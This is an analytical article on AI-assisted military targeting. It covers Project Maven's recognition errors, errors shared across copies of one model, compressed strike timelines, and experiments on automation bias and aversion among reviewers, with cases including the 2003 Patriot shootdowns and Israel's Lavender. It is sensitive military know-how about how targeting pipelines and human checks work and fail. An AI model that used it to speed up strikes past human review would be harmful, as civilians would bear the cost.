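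Results on drones have also been poor. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses an attempt to reuse Maven's algorithms on autonomous drones in the Pacific. The algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on these drones. She attributes this partly to late deliveries, bureaucratic disputes and the difficulty of fitting the software to many types of aircraft, so the poor results do not reflect accuracy alone.

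No official accuracy figures for the current version of Maven appear to be public, although the US military has reportedly used it in the 2026 war against Iran. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. The published figures from 2021 and 2024 can't establish how well today's version works, because developers have had time to retrain or replace the software since then. In the radar experiments of 2025 and 2026, recent networks still lost much of their accuracy when the scene or the angle changed, which is a reason to ask for new figures before assuming that the problem has gone.

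### Shared errors

When an armed force installs one trained model on many drones or in many headquarters, every copy has the same weights. Two copies that receive the same image and use the same settings will normally give the same answer, even when it is wrong, so using one copy to check another is almost useless.

In the district with 50 launchers, an independent checker with the same error rates who reviewed all 244 reports would confirm about 40 of the 45 true ones and 4 of the 199 false ones, so about 91% of the confirmed reports would be right. A second copy of the original software reviewing the same images would confirm all 244, and 18% would be right, as before.

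Shared errors also come in groups. Imagine 100 drones running the same model, each examining a different farm truck that carries the same kind of irrigation pipe. If each drone had an independent 2% chance of mistaking its truck for a launcher, the force could expect about two false reports. If the error comes from the way the pipes look, the drones may get all 100 trucks right or nearly all of them wrong. The error rate could still average 2% over time, with one bad day in fifty, but on that day a commander would suddenly receive nearly 100 false launcher reports that seemed to confirm one another.

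The copies rarely process identical images, and a different angle or better light may let one of them avoid the mistake. Using a different model helps only to the extent that it makes different errors. The two networks Shaya compared had different designs and had first learned from different images, but both relied on the background because they finished their training on the same dataset. People can share errors too, for instance when analysts learn from the same manual or hear the same mistaken briefing.

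The scale of the problem depends on how widely a force uses one model. Manson told Bateman that every US combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or a function, has the Maven Smart System. The platform can run many recognisers. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. Two commands would share an error only where they used the same recogniser, or recognisers with the same gap in their training.

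Copies of a model are also easier to correct than human analysts. In Bateman and Manson's account of early 2022, staff supporting Ukraine pressed technology companies for better algorithms and had the algorithms retrained overnight on new images. Engineers can install a corrected model everywhere, whereas retraining thousands of analysts would take months. But an update can also spread a new fault to every copy, so testers have to repeat their measurements after each change.

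## How does a lighter operator workload shorten the time to a strike?

Even software that makes many mistakes can save an operator hours, because rejecting a false report usually takes less time than searching a landscape by eye. The software searches the imagery, cues the operator, fills in a record of the target and proposes a weapon. Fewer people can then handle more targets, and each target waits less between stages.

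Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Satellites add far more material. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a 2022 estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Software can examine all the images and alert an analyst only when it detects something.

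The analyst then needs to know what other sensors recorded at that place and which friendly units are nearby. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, estimated that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering such data and 3% analysing it. The Maven Smart System puts the data on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. CSIS says the software can also rank the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen.

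Much of the remaining time saving comes from shorter waits. When each stage has its own computer system, somebody has to copy the coordinates across, send a message and wait for a reply. Stanley described analysts "swiveling between eight disconnected screens". With a shared record, the next person can start as soon as the last one finishes, and nobody can mistype a coordinate while copying it. But some of those waits also gave staff an unplanned chance to look again.

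### A stage-time model

The time to a strike is the sum of the times for each stage, including any waiting. In this invented example, recognition software shortens only the search and recognition stage:

| Stage | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Search and recognition | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Human checking | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Choosing a weapon | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
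| Passing the order and reaching the target | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 60 minutes | 22 minutes |

Making search and recognition 20 times faster makes the whole cycle only 2.7 times faster. Further improvements to the search can save at most 2 minutes. Human checking, which took a fifth of the original hour, now takes more than half of the total, so it is the next delay to cut. Eliminating both the search and the choice of weapon would still leave 17 minutes, too long for a commander who wanted to strike within 15.

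The software also sends more targets to the checker. Without it, one analyst finds a target every 40 minutes, or 1.5 an hour. At 12 minutes per check, one checker spends 18 minutes of each hour on them. With the software, the analyst can find 30 an hour, but the checker can get through only 5. After an hour, 25 targets are waiting, and clearing them will take five hours. To keep up, the commander can add five checkers, discard most of the cues or cut each check to 2 minutes. If most of the cues are false, as in the earlier example of the district with 50 launchers, the checkers will also spend most of their time on harmless vehicles.

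### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

Google was an early partner in Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017. It withdrew the next year after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

Cukor wanted to connect intelligence work more closely with military operations, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps shared his interest. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the process from finding a target to firing at it, beginning with simulations and ending with live rounds at practice targets. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles matched to the exercises. At least 21 companies took part.

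In 2022 the Pentagon divided responsibility for Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took over the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences. NGA Maven is a tool for analysing imagery, and the Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform for combining many kinds of intelligence (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘unchained’*, 2025). Officials sometimes say "Maven" without saying which they mean.

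Palantir later added large language models, which let users ask questions in ordinary language and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. In November 2024 it announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude model to classified networks. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop terms restricting the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Claude within six months. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

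In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg decided to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a status intended to give it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Stanley put the number of users at more than 50,000 in May. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was also using the system for logistics, supply chains and budget data.

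### Sources of the reported figures

Probasco wrote that in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, an 18th Airborne Corps targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. She deliberately left out operational details, so readers cannot tell whether "performance" means speed, the number of targets or accuracy. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, repeated the comparison in a speech that the agency published as *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025).

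The figure of 1,000 recommendations an hour began as a goal for human decisions. According to Probasco, Army leaders hoped that units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, and Whitworth later called this a "new vision". The figure includes targets that people dismiss, so it does not mean 1,000 strikes an hour.

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. This fivefold increase matches a claim by an anonymous NGA official in her book. According to CSIS, the official credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with another fivefold gain. If both estimates are right, the rate before computer vision was about 100 targets a day. These figures describe how many targets the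 system could process, and the number that people examined or forces attacked may have been lower.

The number of strikes on Iran is better documented publicly. Defense One (2026) reported, from CENTCOM fact sheets and other military statements, that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says the Maven Smart System helped, and that the number was ten times what was possible before the system existed. However, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* that the campaign followed "months and in some cases years" of planning against these targets, so staff had done much of the targeting work before the first day. Manson said in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

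Judging by later totals, the software's capacity does not seem to have limited the pace of the campaign. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, reports more than 13,000 targets struck, about 340 a day over 38 days. If the system could really process 5,000 targets a day, its capacity was nearly 15 times the number US forces struck each day. The limit may have been the supply of aircraft and weapons, the number of worthwhile targets or the time people took to check them.

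Officials' claims about speed also refer to different parts of the process. Stanley credited the Maven Smart System and a related data platform with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in CENTCOM's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Both claims could be true, because one stage can take seconds in a cycle that takes hours. Whitworth described more of the cycle, saying that in one exercise a targeting cell cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes.

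According to ExecutiveGov, Whitworth has also said that NGA routinely produces machine-generated intelligence that "has not been touched by human hands", and labels it so that the president and military commanders know how it was made. In September 2025 Politico reported that he predicted Maven would begin sending such intelligence to combatant commanders by June 2026. This would remove the delay while an analyst writes a report, but the officer who receives the intelligence could then be the first person to judge whether it is right.

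### Seconds per target

As a rough estimate, a cell of 20 people meeting the Army's goal would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each recommendation. Together, they have 72,000 seconds of working time in an hour to divide among 1,000 recommendations.

This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has reported that 20 people handled 1,000 recommendations in an hour. Probasco mentions the 20 people as an exercise result and, in the same paragraph, the 1,000 decisions as a separate hope for the future.

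The 72-second figure is also based on all 20 people reviewing targets without a break. If two people had to check each recommendation independently, each person would have 36 seconds. If only five of the 20 reviewed targets while the others planned strikes and spoke to firing units, each recommendation would get 18 seconds. The cell would need 167 reviewers to give every recommendation 10 minutes.

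Reviewers need not divide their time equally, though. If 900 of the recommendations were obvious mistakes that took 20 seconds each to dismiss, the 20 people would have 9 minutes for each of the other 100. This depends on the reviewers correctly judging within 20 seconds which recommendations are obvious mistakes.

### Machine vision in Ukraine's attack drones

In Ukraine, software also helps drones complete the last part of an attack, mainly to counter jamming. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. A jammer near the target can drown out the radio signals, and a drone flying low may also lose its connection behind hills or buildings.

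With machine-vision guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the radio link still works. A computer on the drone then tracks the marked object and steers towards it. Jamming the link after that no longer stops the attack.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80% and cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These are wartime estimates rather than results of a controlled trial, but the two sets of figures are roughly consistent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a crew needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average, which is nearly seven at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. If each attempt still takes 20 minutes, the average time to a successful strike falls from 133 minutes to 27.

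Drones with this guidance were still a small minority in 2025. That July, the software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. According to Stanley's 2026 statement, Ukraine produces millions of drones a year, many costing less than $1,000.

In these figures, an attack counts as successful if the drone hit what the pilot was aiming at, whether or not it was a legitimate target. Jamming can also block the pilot's video and any command to abort the attack. If a family walks up to the vehicle after the connection fails, the pilot may be unable to see them or stop the drone. Some crews on both sides instead use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. The pilot can watch and steer until impact, but the cable limits range and can snag or break.

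The pilot has still chosen the target. If the drone lost that target and searched for another one after the connection failed, no pilot could check the new choice.

### Is the saved time spent on checking?

Supporters of these systems say automation gives people more time to use their judgement. CSIS concludes that the Maven Smart System can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Cukor estimates that an analyst spends 58 minutes of every hour gathering data, which leaves 2 minutes for analysis. If software cut the gathering to 10 minutes, the analyst could spend 20 minutes on analysis and still finish in half the time.

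Probasco describes soldiers who paid close enough attention to the software to notice that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed. They worked with the developers to improve it.

Critics say that armed forces spend the saved time on more targets. A targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which would cut his average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. GZERO Media reports Manson's view that the pace is eroding people's ability to verify or cross-check. It also recounts her description of an artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" with little information about why the system had flagged each target. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may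 move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Military leaders have often judged these systems by their speed, which gives their staff a reason to spend saved time on more targets. Probasco writes that the general who championed the Scarlet Dragon work measured progress by targeting efficiency. Whitworth told his 2025 audience that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then proposed measuring success by how quickly NGA's models reached a conclusion.

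Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that NGA's analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision. If the number of analysts and their hours stayed the same, the average time per image fell by 29%. They may still have checked possible targets as carefully as before, by skipping empty images and spending longer on the rest. But the pressure to work faster will probably grow. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, Whitworth's successor, told Congress that the volume of data entering the agency will more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

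Usage records could help show which side is right. Because reviewers work on a screen, the software can log how long they examine each target, whether they open a second source and what they decide. If supporters are right, reviewers should spend at least as long on each target as they did before the software arrived, and consult more sources. Critics would expect the time per target to fall as the number of targets rises, especially on the busiest days. The comparison would also need to account for how many reviewers were on duty, since a headquarters that doubles both its targets and its reviewers has not reduced the time available for each check.

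The share of recommendations that people reject is harder to interpret. A low rejection rate could mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewers are careless. To tell the difference, auditors would need to compare a sample of decisions with the best later evidence of what was at each location.

Campaign totals cannot settle the question either, because the time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers. At 340 strikes a day, 100 reviewers working eight hours each would have more than two hours for each target struck, while five would have about seven minutes. Reviewers in both cases would have less time per target if they also examined many targets that they rejected.

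The Department of War's inspector general has examined how NGA took over Maven, but the final report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, and its only recommendation are classified.

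## Does a person who reviews the machine's output catch its errors?

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). The person making that decision may still fail to notice that a target report is wrong. Reviewers can fail by trusting the software too much or too little, and giving them more time does not necessarily fix either problem.

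### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst approves the label "rocket launcher" although the video shows farmhands unloading pipe. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a real launcher because it has no box around it. Reviewing target reports can correct only errors of commission, since the reports don't include targets the software missed.

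Reviewers can also lose vigilance. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Reviewing the output of accurate recognition software is a similar job, because the errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

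Better software can make its remaining errors harder to catch, because reviewers come to trust it. Suppose a recogniser makes 20 errors in 100 reports and its reviewers catch 80% of them, which leaves 4. An improved version makes only 5 errors in 100 reports, but its reviewers check less carefully and catch 20%, which also leaves 4. These figures are invented, and in practice the improvement may well outweigh the loss of attention, but testing the software alone would not show whether it does.

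Tiredness can also affect people's confidence. In an experiment on spotting undersea threats, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* found that automatic cues did not improve detection or classification while participants were alert. As participants tired, they maintained their detection performance with the cues but became more confident in their false alarms. A tired analyst's confidence may therefore mislead a commander who relies on it.

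The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

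### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can catch an error only with enough time to look, evidence that the machine did not supply, and the authority to refuse. In *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*, Sharma recalls the well-known case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who had all three. In 1983 Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a malfunction. He had a few minutes to decide. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles reported, and ground radar had not confirmed them. It was his job to tell his superiors whether the alarm was genuine.

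An analyst who receives the report "rocket launcher, 0.8" for the farm truck may have none of these advantages. If the analyst has only the image that the software labelled, checking whether the tubes look like rocket tubes won't reveal the error, because that resemblance caused it. More time with the same image would add little, but a radio intercept or a view of the truck being unloaded might quickly show what it is carrying.

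### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested what people do when they have time and authority but no way to check a machine's advice. Participants saw eight overhead pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each picture that meant "enemy" or "civilian". One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants chose which symbol they thought it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants chose again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

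The first experiment used 135 university students, and the second used 423 American adults online. In trials where the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. The online group reversed theirs 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot disagreed in half of the trials, and participants almost never changed an answer when it agreed, so accuracy over all trials fell about half as much.

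The students deferred about as often to a robot projected on a screen as to one in the room. In the online experiment, people changed their minds 65% of the time even when the advice came from a plain machine in a text box. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Participants were more likely to keep their first answer if they felt sure of it, and less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies.

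Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They could no longer see the symbol to check it, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. If the robot had been as good as they believed, following it would have improved their accuracy. The experiment shows that people readily accept a claim of competence they cannot test. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

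### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In a larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. A guide showed three features to compare: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, each person had ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer. Participants could check this advice themselves in the first five real rounds but not in the last five, which were harder because one of the three features was completely hidden.

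Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Because the advice was random, it must have matched their first answer in about half the rounds. If they changed their answers only when the advice disagreed, they did so in about 46% of those rounds, which is closer than 23% to Holbrook and colleagues' results.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it, combining knowledge, familiarity and practical experience into one score. In their model, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a little more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make people more trusting before further learning makes them more careful. However, the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through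 a course.

The participants were also poor at the task. In the untimed practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing. A person who cannot tell the aircraft apart cannot check the advice, so general wariness of AI would not have helped the participants much.

### Military participants

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check every answer against the guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and views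 of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The cadets had five easier rounds each, 1,180 in all, and 44% of rounds came with AI advice. That gives about 520 trials, close to the 516 in the analysis.

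The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets scored 77% during practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, knew more about AI, and took the survey three years later. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but accept that their experiment cannot prove it. Cadets are also students who have not spent months working with one system.

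*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to operational conditions. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a targeting decision-support system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but that the difference disappeared when they were given more detailed information.

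This study is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. But a reviewer who rejects some recommendations isn't necessarily good at spotting wrong targets, since someone who distrusts software may reject good and bad recommendations alike. Participants also knew that no bomb would fall, and they may have been more careful because researchers were watching. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations.

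In Australia, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested software that labels objects on a screen. Participants chose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without the labels. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where people felt confident in what they saw themselves. In a related article, the Australian Army Research Centre warned against assuming that people always give data from such software some weight.

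These results may differ partly because the tasks differed in difficulty. *Transparent systems, opaque results* lists four influences on how much people rely on an aid: the difficulty of the task, the aid's reliability, how well users can understand it, and whether it only describes a situation or also recommends an action. The Australian participants could see the scene and largely ignored the labels, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants could no longer see the evidence and usually deferred. If difficulty is the main reason, reviewers will rely on the software most in doubtful cases, where they are least able to correct it.

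### Volunteers and trained operators

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public could stand in for the relatively junior personnel who would identify aircraft. The later experiment is evidence against this, because the cadets were much better at the task than the public and followed wrong advice less than half as often. A trained image analyst would probably do even better on familiar vehicles.

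Experience does not remove the problem, though. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Unlike the participants in the drone experiment, these radiologists could see the full image and were trained to interpret it.

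Operators differ from volunteers and radiologists in ways that could make them better or worse at catching errors. They may have seen the system be right hundreds of times, work long shifts and have a commander waiting for an answer, but they may also know the area, have access to other intelligence and face punishment for a bad strike. No published experiment appears to have measured how often trained operators catch errors in a deployed recognition system during normal work.

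### How much a reviewer improves the reports

In the earlier example, software searching a district with 50 rocket launchers produced 45 true reports and 199 false ones. A reviewer improves on that 18% reliability only by treating the two kinds of report differently:

share of approvals that are right = (a × 45) ÷ (a × 45 + (1 − r) × 199)

where a is the share of true reports that the reviewer approves and r is the share of false reports that the reviewer rejects.

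| Reviewer | True reports approved | False reports approved | Approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Approves 95% of true reports, rejects 20% of false ones | 43 | 159 | 21% |
| Approves 95% of true reports, rejects 46% of false ones | 43 | 107 | 28% |
| Approves 95% of true reports, rejects 80% of false ones | 43 | 40 | 52% |
| Rejects half of all reports at random | about 22 | about 100 | 18% |

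The second and third reviewers resist wrong advice about as often as the least and most experienced radiologists did. This comparison is rough because rating a mammogram is a different task. The reviewer who rejects 80% of false reports is much more careful, but still approves almost as many harmless trucks as launchers. For 90% of approvals to be right, a reviewer who approves 95% of true reports would have to reject almost 98% of false ones.

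Weak review may do harm. The second reviewer approves the machine's mistaken label on 159 harmless trucks. An officer later in the engagement cycle may skip further checks because of that approval, although it raises the chance that a report is right by only three percentage points.

The last row shows why aversion alone is not a safeguard. Rejecting half the reports at random halves the number of harmless trucks approved, but it also discards half of the launchers and leaves the remaining reports as unreliable as before.

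### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. On 2 April another Patriot hit a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot.

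Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. Units relied on the automated settings by default, as was established practice, and this made the failures worse.

The British military's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found shortcomings in the time, information and training that the battery's crew had for checking the system's identification. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado did not reply to the system's identification challenge, and the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft nearby. They had the authority to hold fire, but their training had concentrated on recognising typical threats and had not taught them to look for false alarms.

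Patriot classified objects from their radar tracks, mainly by how they moved, so the accidents provide no evidence about the accuracy of modern image recognition. They do show that trained crews have acted on a wrong classification in combat, but not how often this happens, because when a crew correctly overruled the system, no aircraft was lost and no inquiry followed.

### Clicking "accept"

An American artillery targeter told Katrina Manson that he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". According to GZERO Media, he was sceptical of the software at first and then came round to it. His change of heart could be a reasonable response to software that kept proving right, or the start of the inattention that good performance encourages. This is one man's account, reported second-hand, and it does not include how many of the targets he accepted were wrong.

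### Brief checks on Lavender

Accounts of Israel's Lavender system raise the same concern on a larger scale. Lavender ranks people in Gaza by how strongly data about them, such as their phone use and contacts, suggest membership of an armed group. People reviewed its output before strikes, which makes it relevant here, but its error rate has no bearing on the recognisers discussed so far because it does not recognise objects in images.

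In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that its selections were wrong in about 10% of cases. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. An article in *War on the Rocks* cites these accounts as an example of review that has become "checkbox compliance".

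The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts had to independently check whether each target met the conditions in international law and its own directives. An article on the Israel Defense Forces in the journal JUSTICE states that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, though it lists automation bias among the challenges. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the early reports that decisions took seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

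The military's own records could help settle the disagreement, for example on how long each review took and which sources the analyst opened. If the officers' account is right, the length of the check was only part of the problem. Confirming that a target was a man could catch the error if the system had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male civilian, because the check produced no evidence about whether he belonged to an armed group.

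### Remedies

The most direct way to help a reviewer catch errors is to provide evidence that did not come from the recogniser. Suppose a second check also approves 95% of true reports and rejects 80% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the first reviewer's. Of the 83 reports that the careful reviewer approved, it would approve about 41 true and 8 false ones, raising the share that are right from 52% to 84%. A second analyst looking at the same labelled image would achieve much less, since whatever misled the first would probably mislead the second. A radio intercept is more likely to be independent, but an intelligence unit must check that nobody used the original target report to interpret it.

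Software can hide its label until the reviewer has recorded an opinion, but the experiments suggest that this is not enough by itself. Holbrook and colleagues' participants answered first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered before seeing the machine's label. The first judgement would be more useful if the system kept it and sent every disagreement to another person, so that the reviewer could not just give way.

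To make people think for themselves, Holbrook and colleagues also suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals, not identifying targets. Hiding the label also slows the analyst down, and the box that draws attention to a truck still suggests that something is there.

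The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "extensively tested" advice was wrong just as often, so the cadets were responding only to the description. Accurate information about reliability would help reviewers like them, but relying on stated reliability would mislead them if the software were as overconfident as the US Air Force's experimental recogniser was in 2021.

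Explanations can also lead people to trust the software too much. In the Israeli experiments, more information made people as willing to act on the software's recommendations as on those of human officers. This is an improvement only if the recommendations are reliable enough to justify that trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently.

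A targeting cell could test its reviewers directly by planting false reports known to its supervisors, much as airports test baggage screeners by inserting artificial images of weapons into X-ray pictures. The planted reports would also give reviewers a reason to stay alert when real errors are rare. If a reviewer rejected 40 of 50 planted reports, the estimated rejection rate would be 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. The planted reports would have to resemble the software's real mistakes, and the system would have to make it impossible for one to reach a weapon. There appears to be no published trial of this method in military target review.

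A fixed minimum review time would prevent approval by reflex, but reviewers must have something useful to do with the time. Participants in the drone experiment could study the final image for as long as they liked, and the unlimited time did not help them. Reviewing 244 reports would also take more than 40 hours at 10 minutes each, compared with about 80 minutes at 20 seconds each. A commander could reserve the longer review for reports that may lead to a strike, and let analysts quickly dismiss the ones that are obviously wrong.

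**Training.** The best evidence that training helps is indirect. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, and experienced radiologists resisted it better than beginners, but neither study randomly assigned people to training. The content of training probably matters as much as the amount. The Patriot crew had trained to recognise threats but needed practice in recognising false alarms. For image recognition, such training would show analysts the software's actual mistakes, such as pipes labelled as rocket tubes, and the conditions that cause them.

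Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures may require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such a procedure is not showing automation bias, and training the operator would not correct the problem. Smaller rules can have the same effect. If reviewers must justify each refusal in writing but can approve with one click, a tired reviewer with a long queue has a reason to approve. Requiring a short written reason for approvals as well, including the evidence that did not come from the software, would remove that difference and leave a record for auditors to check.

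## Who misidentifies targets more often, people or machines?

Armed forces misidentified targets long before they had recognition software, so the software's error rate means little without the human rate for comparison. Some engineers and analysts expect machines to make fewer fatal mistakes than people. Other people, including soldiers who have made such mistakes, think machines lack the judgement the decision requires. Both sides argue largely from individual cases, several of which involved both people and software.

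### The case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument for machines in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that an armed robot could eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, even if it was not perfect. A robot feels no fear, anger or fatigue, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has more evidence.

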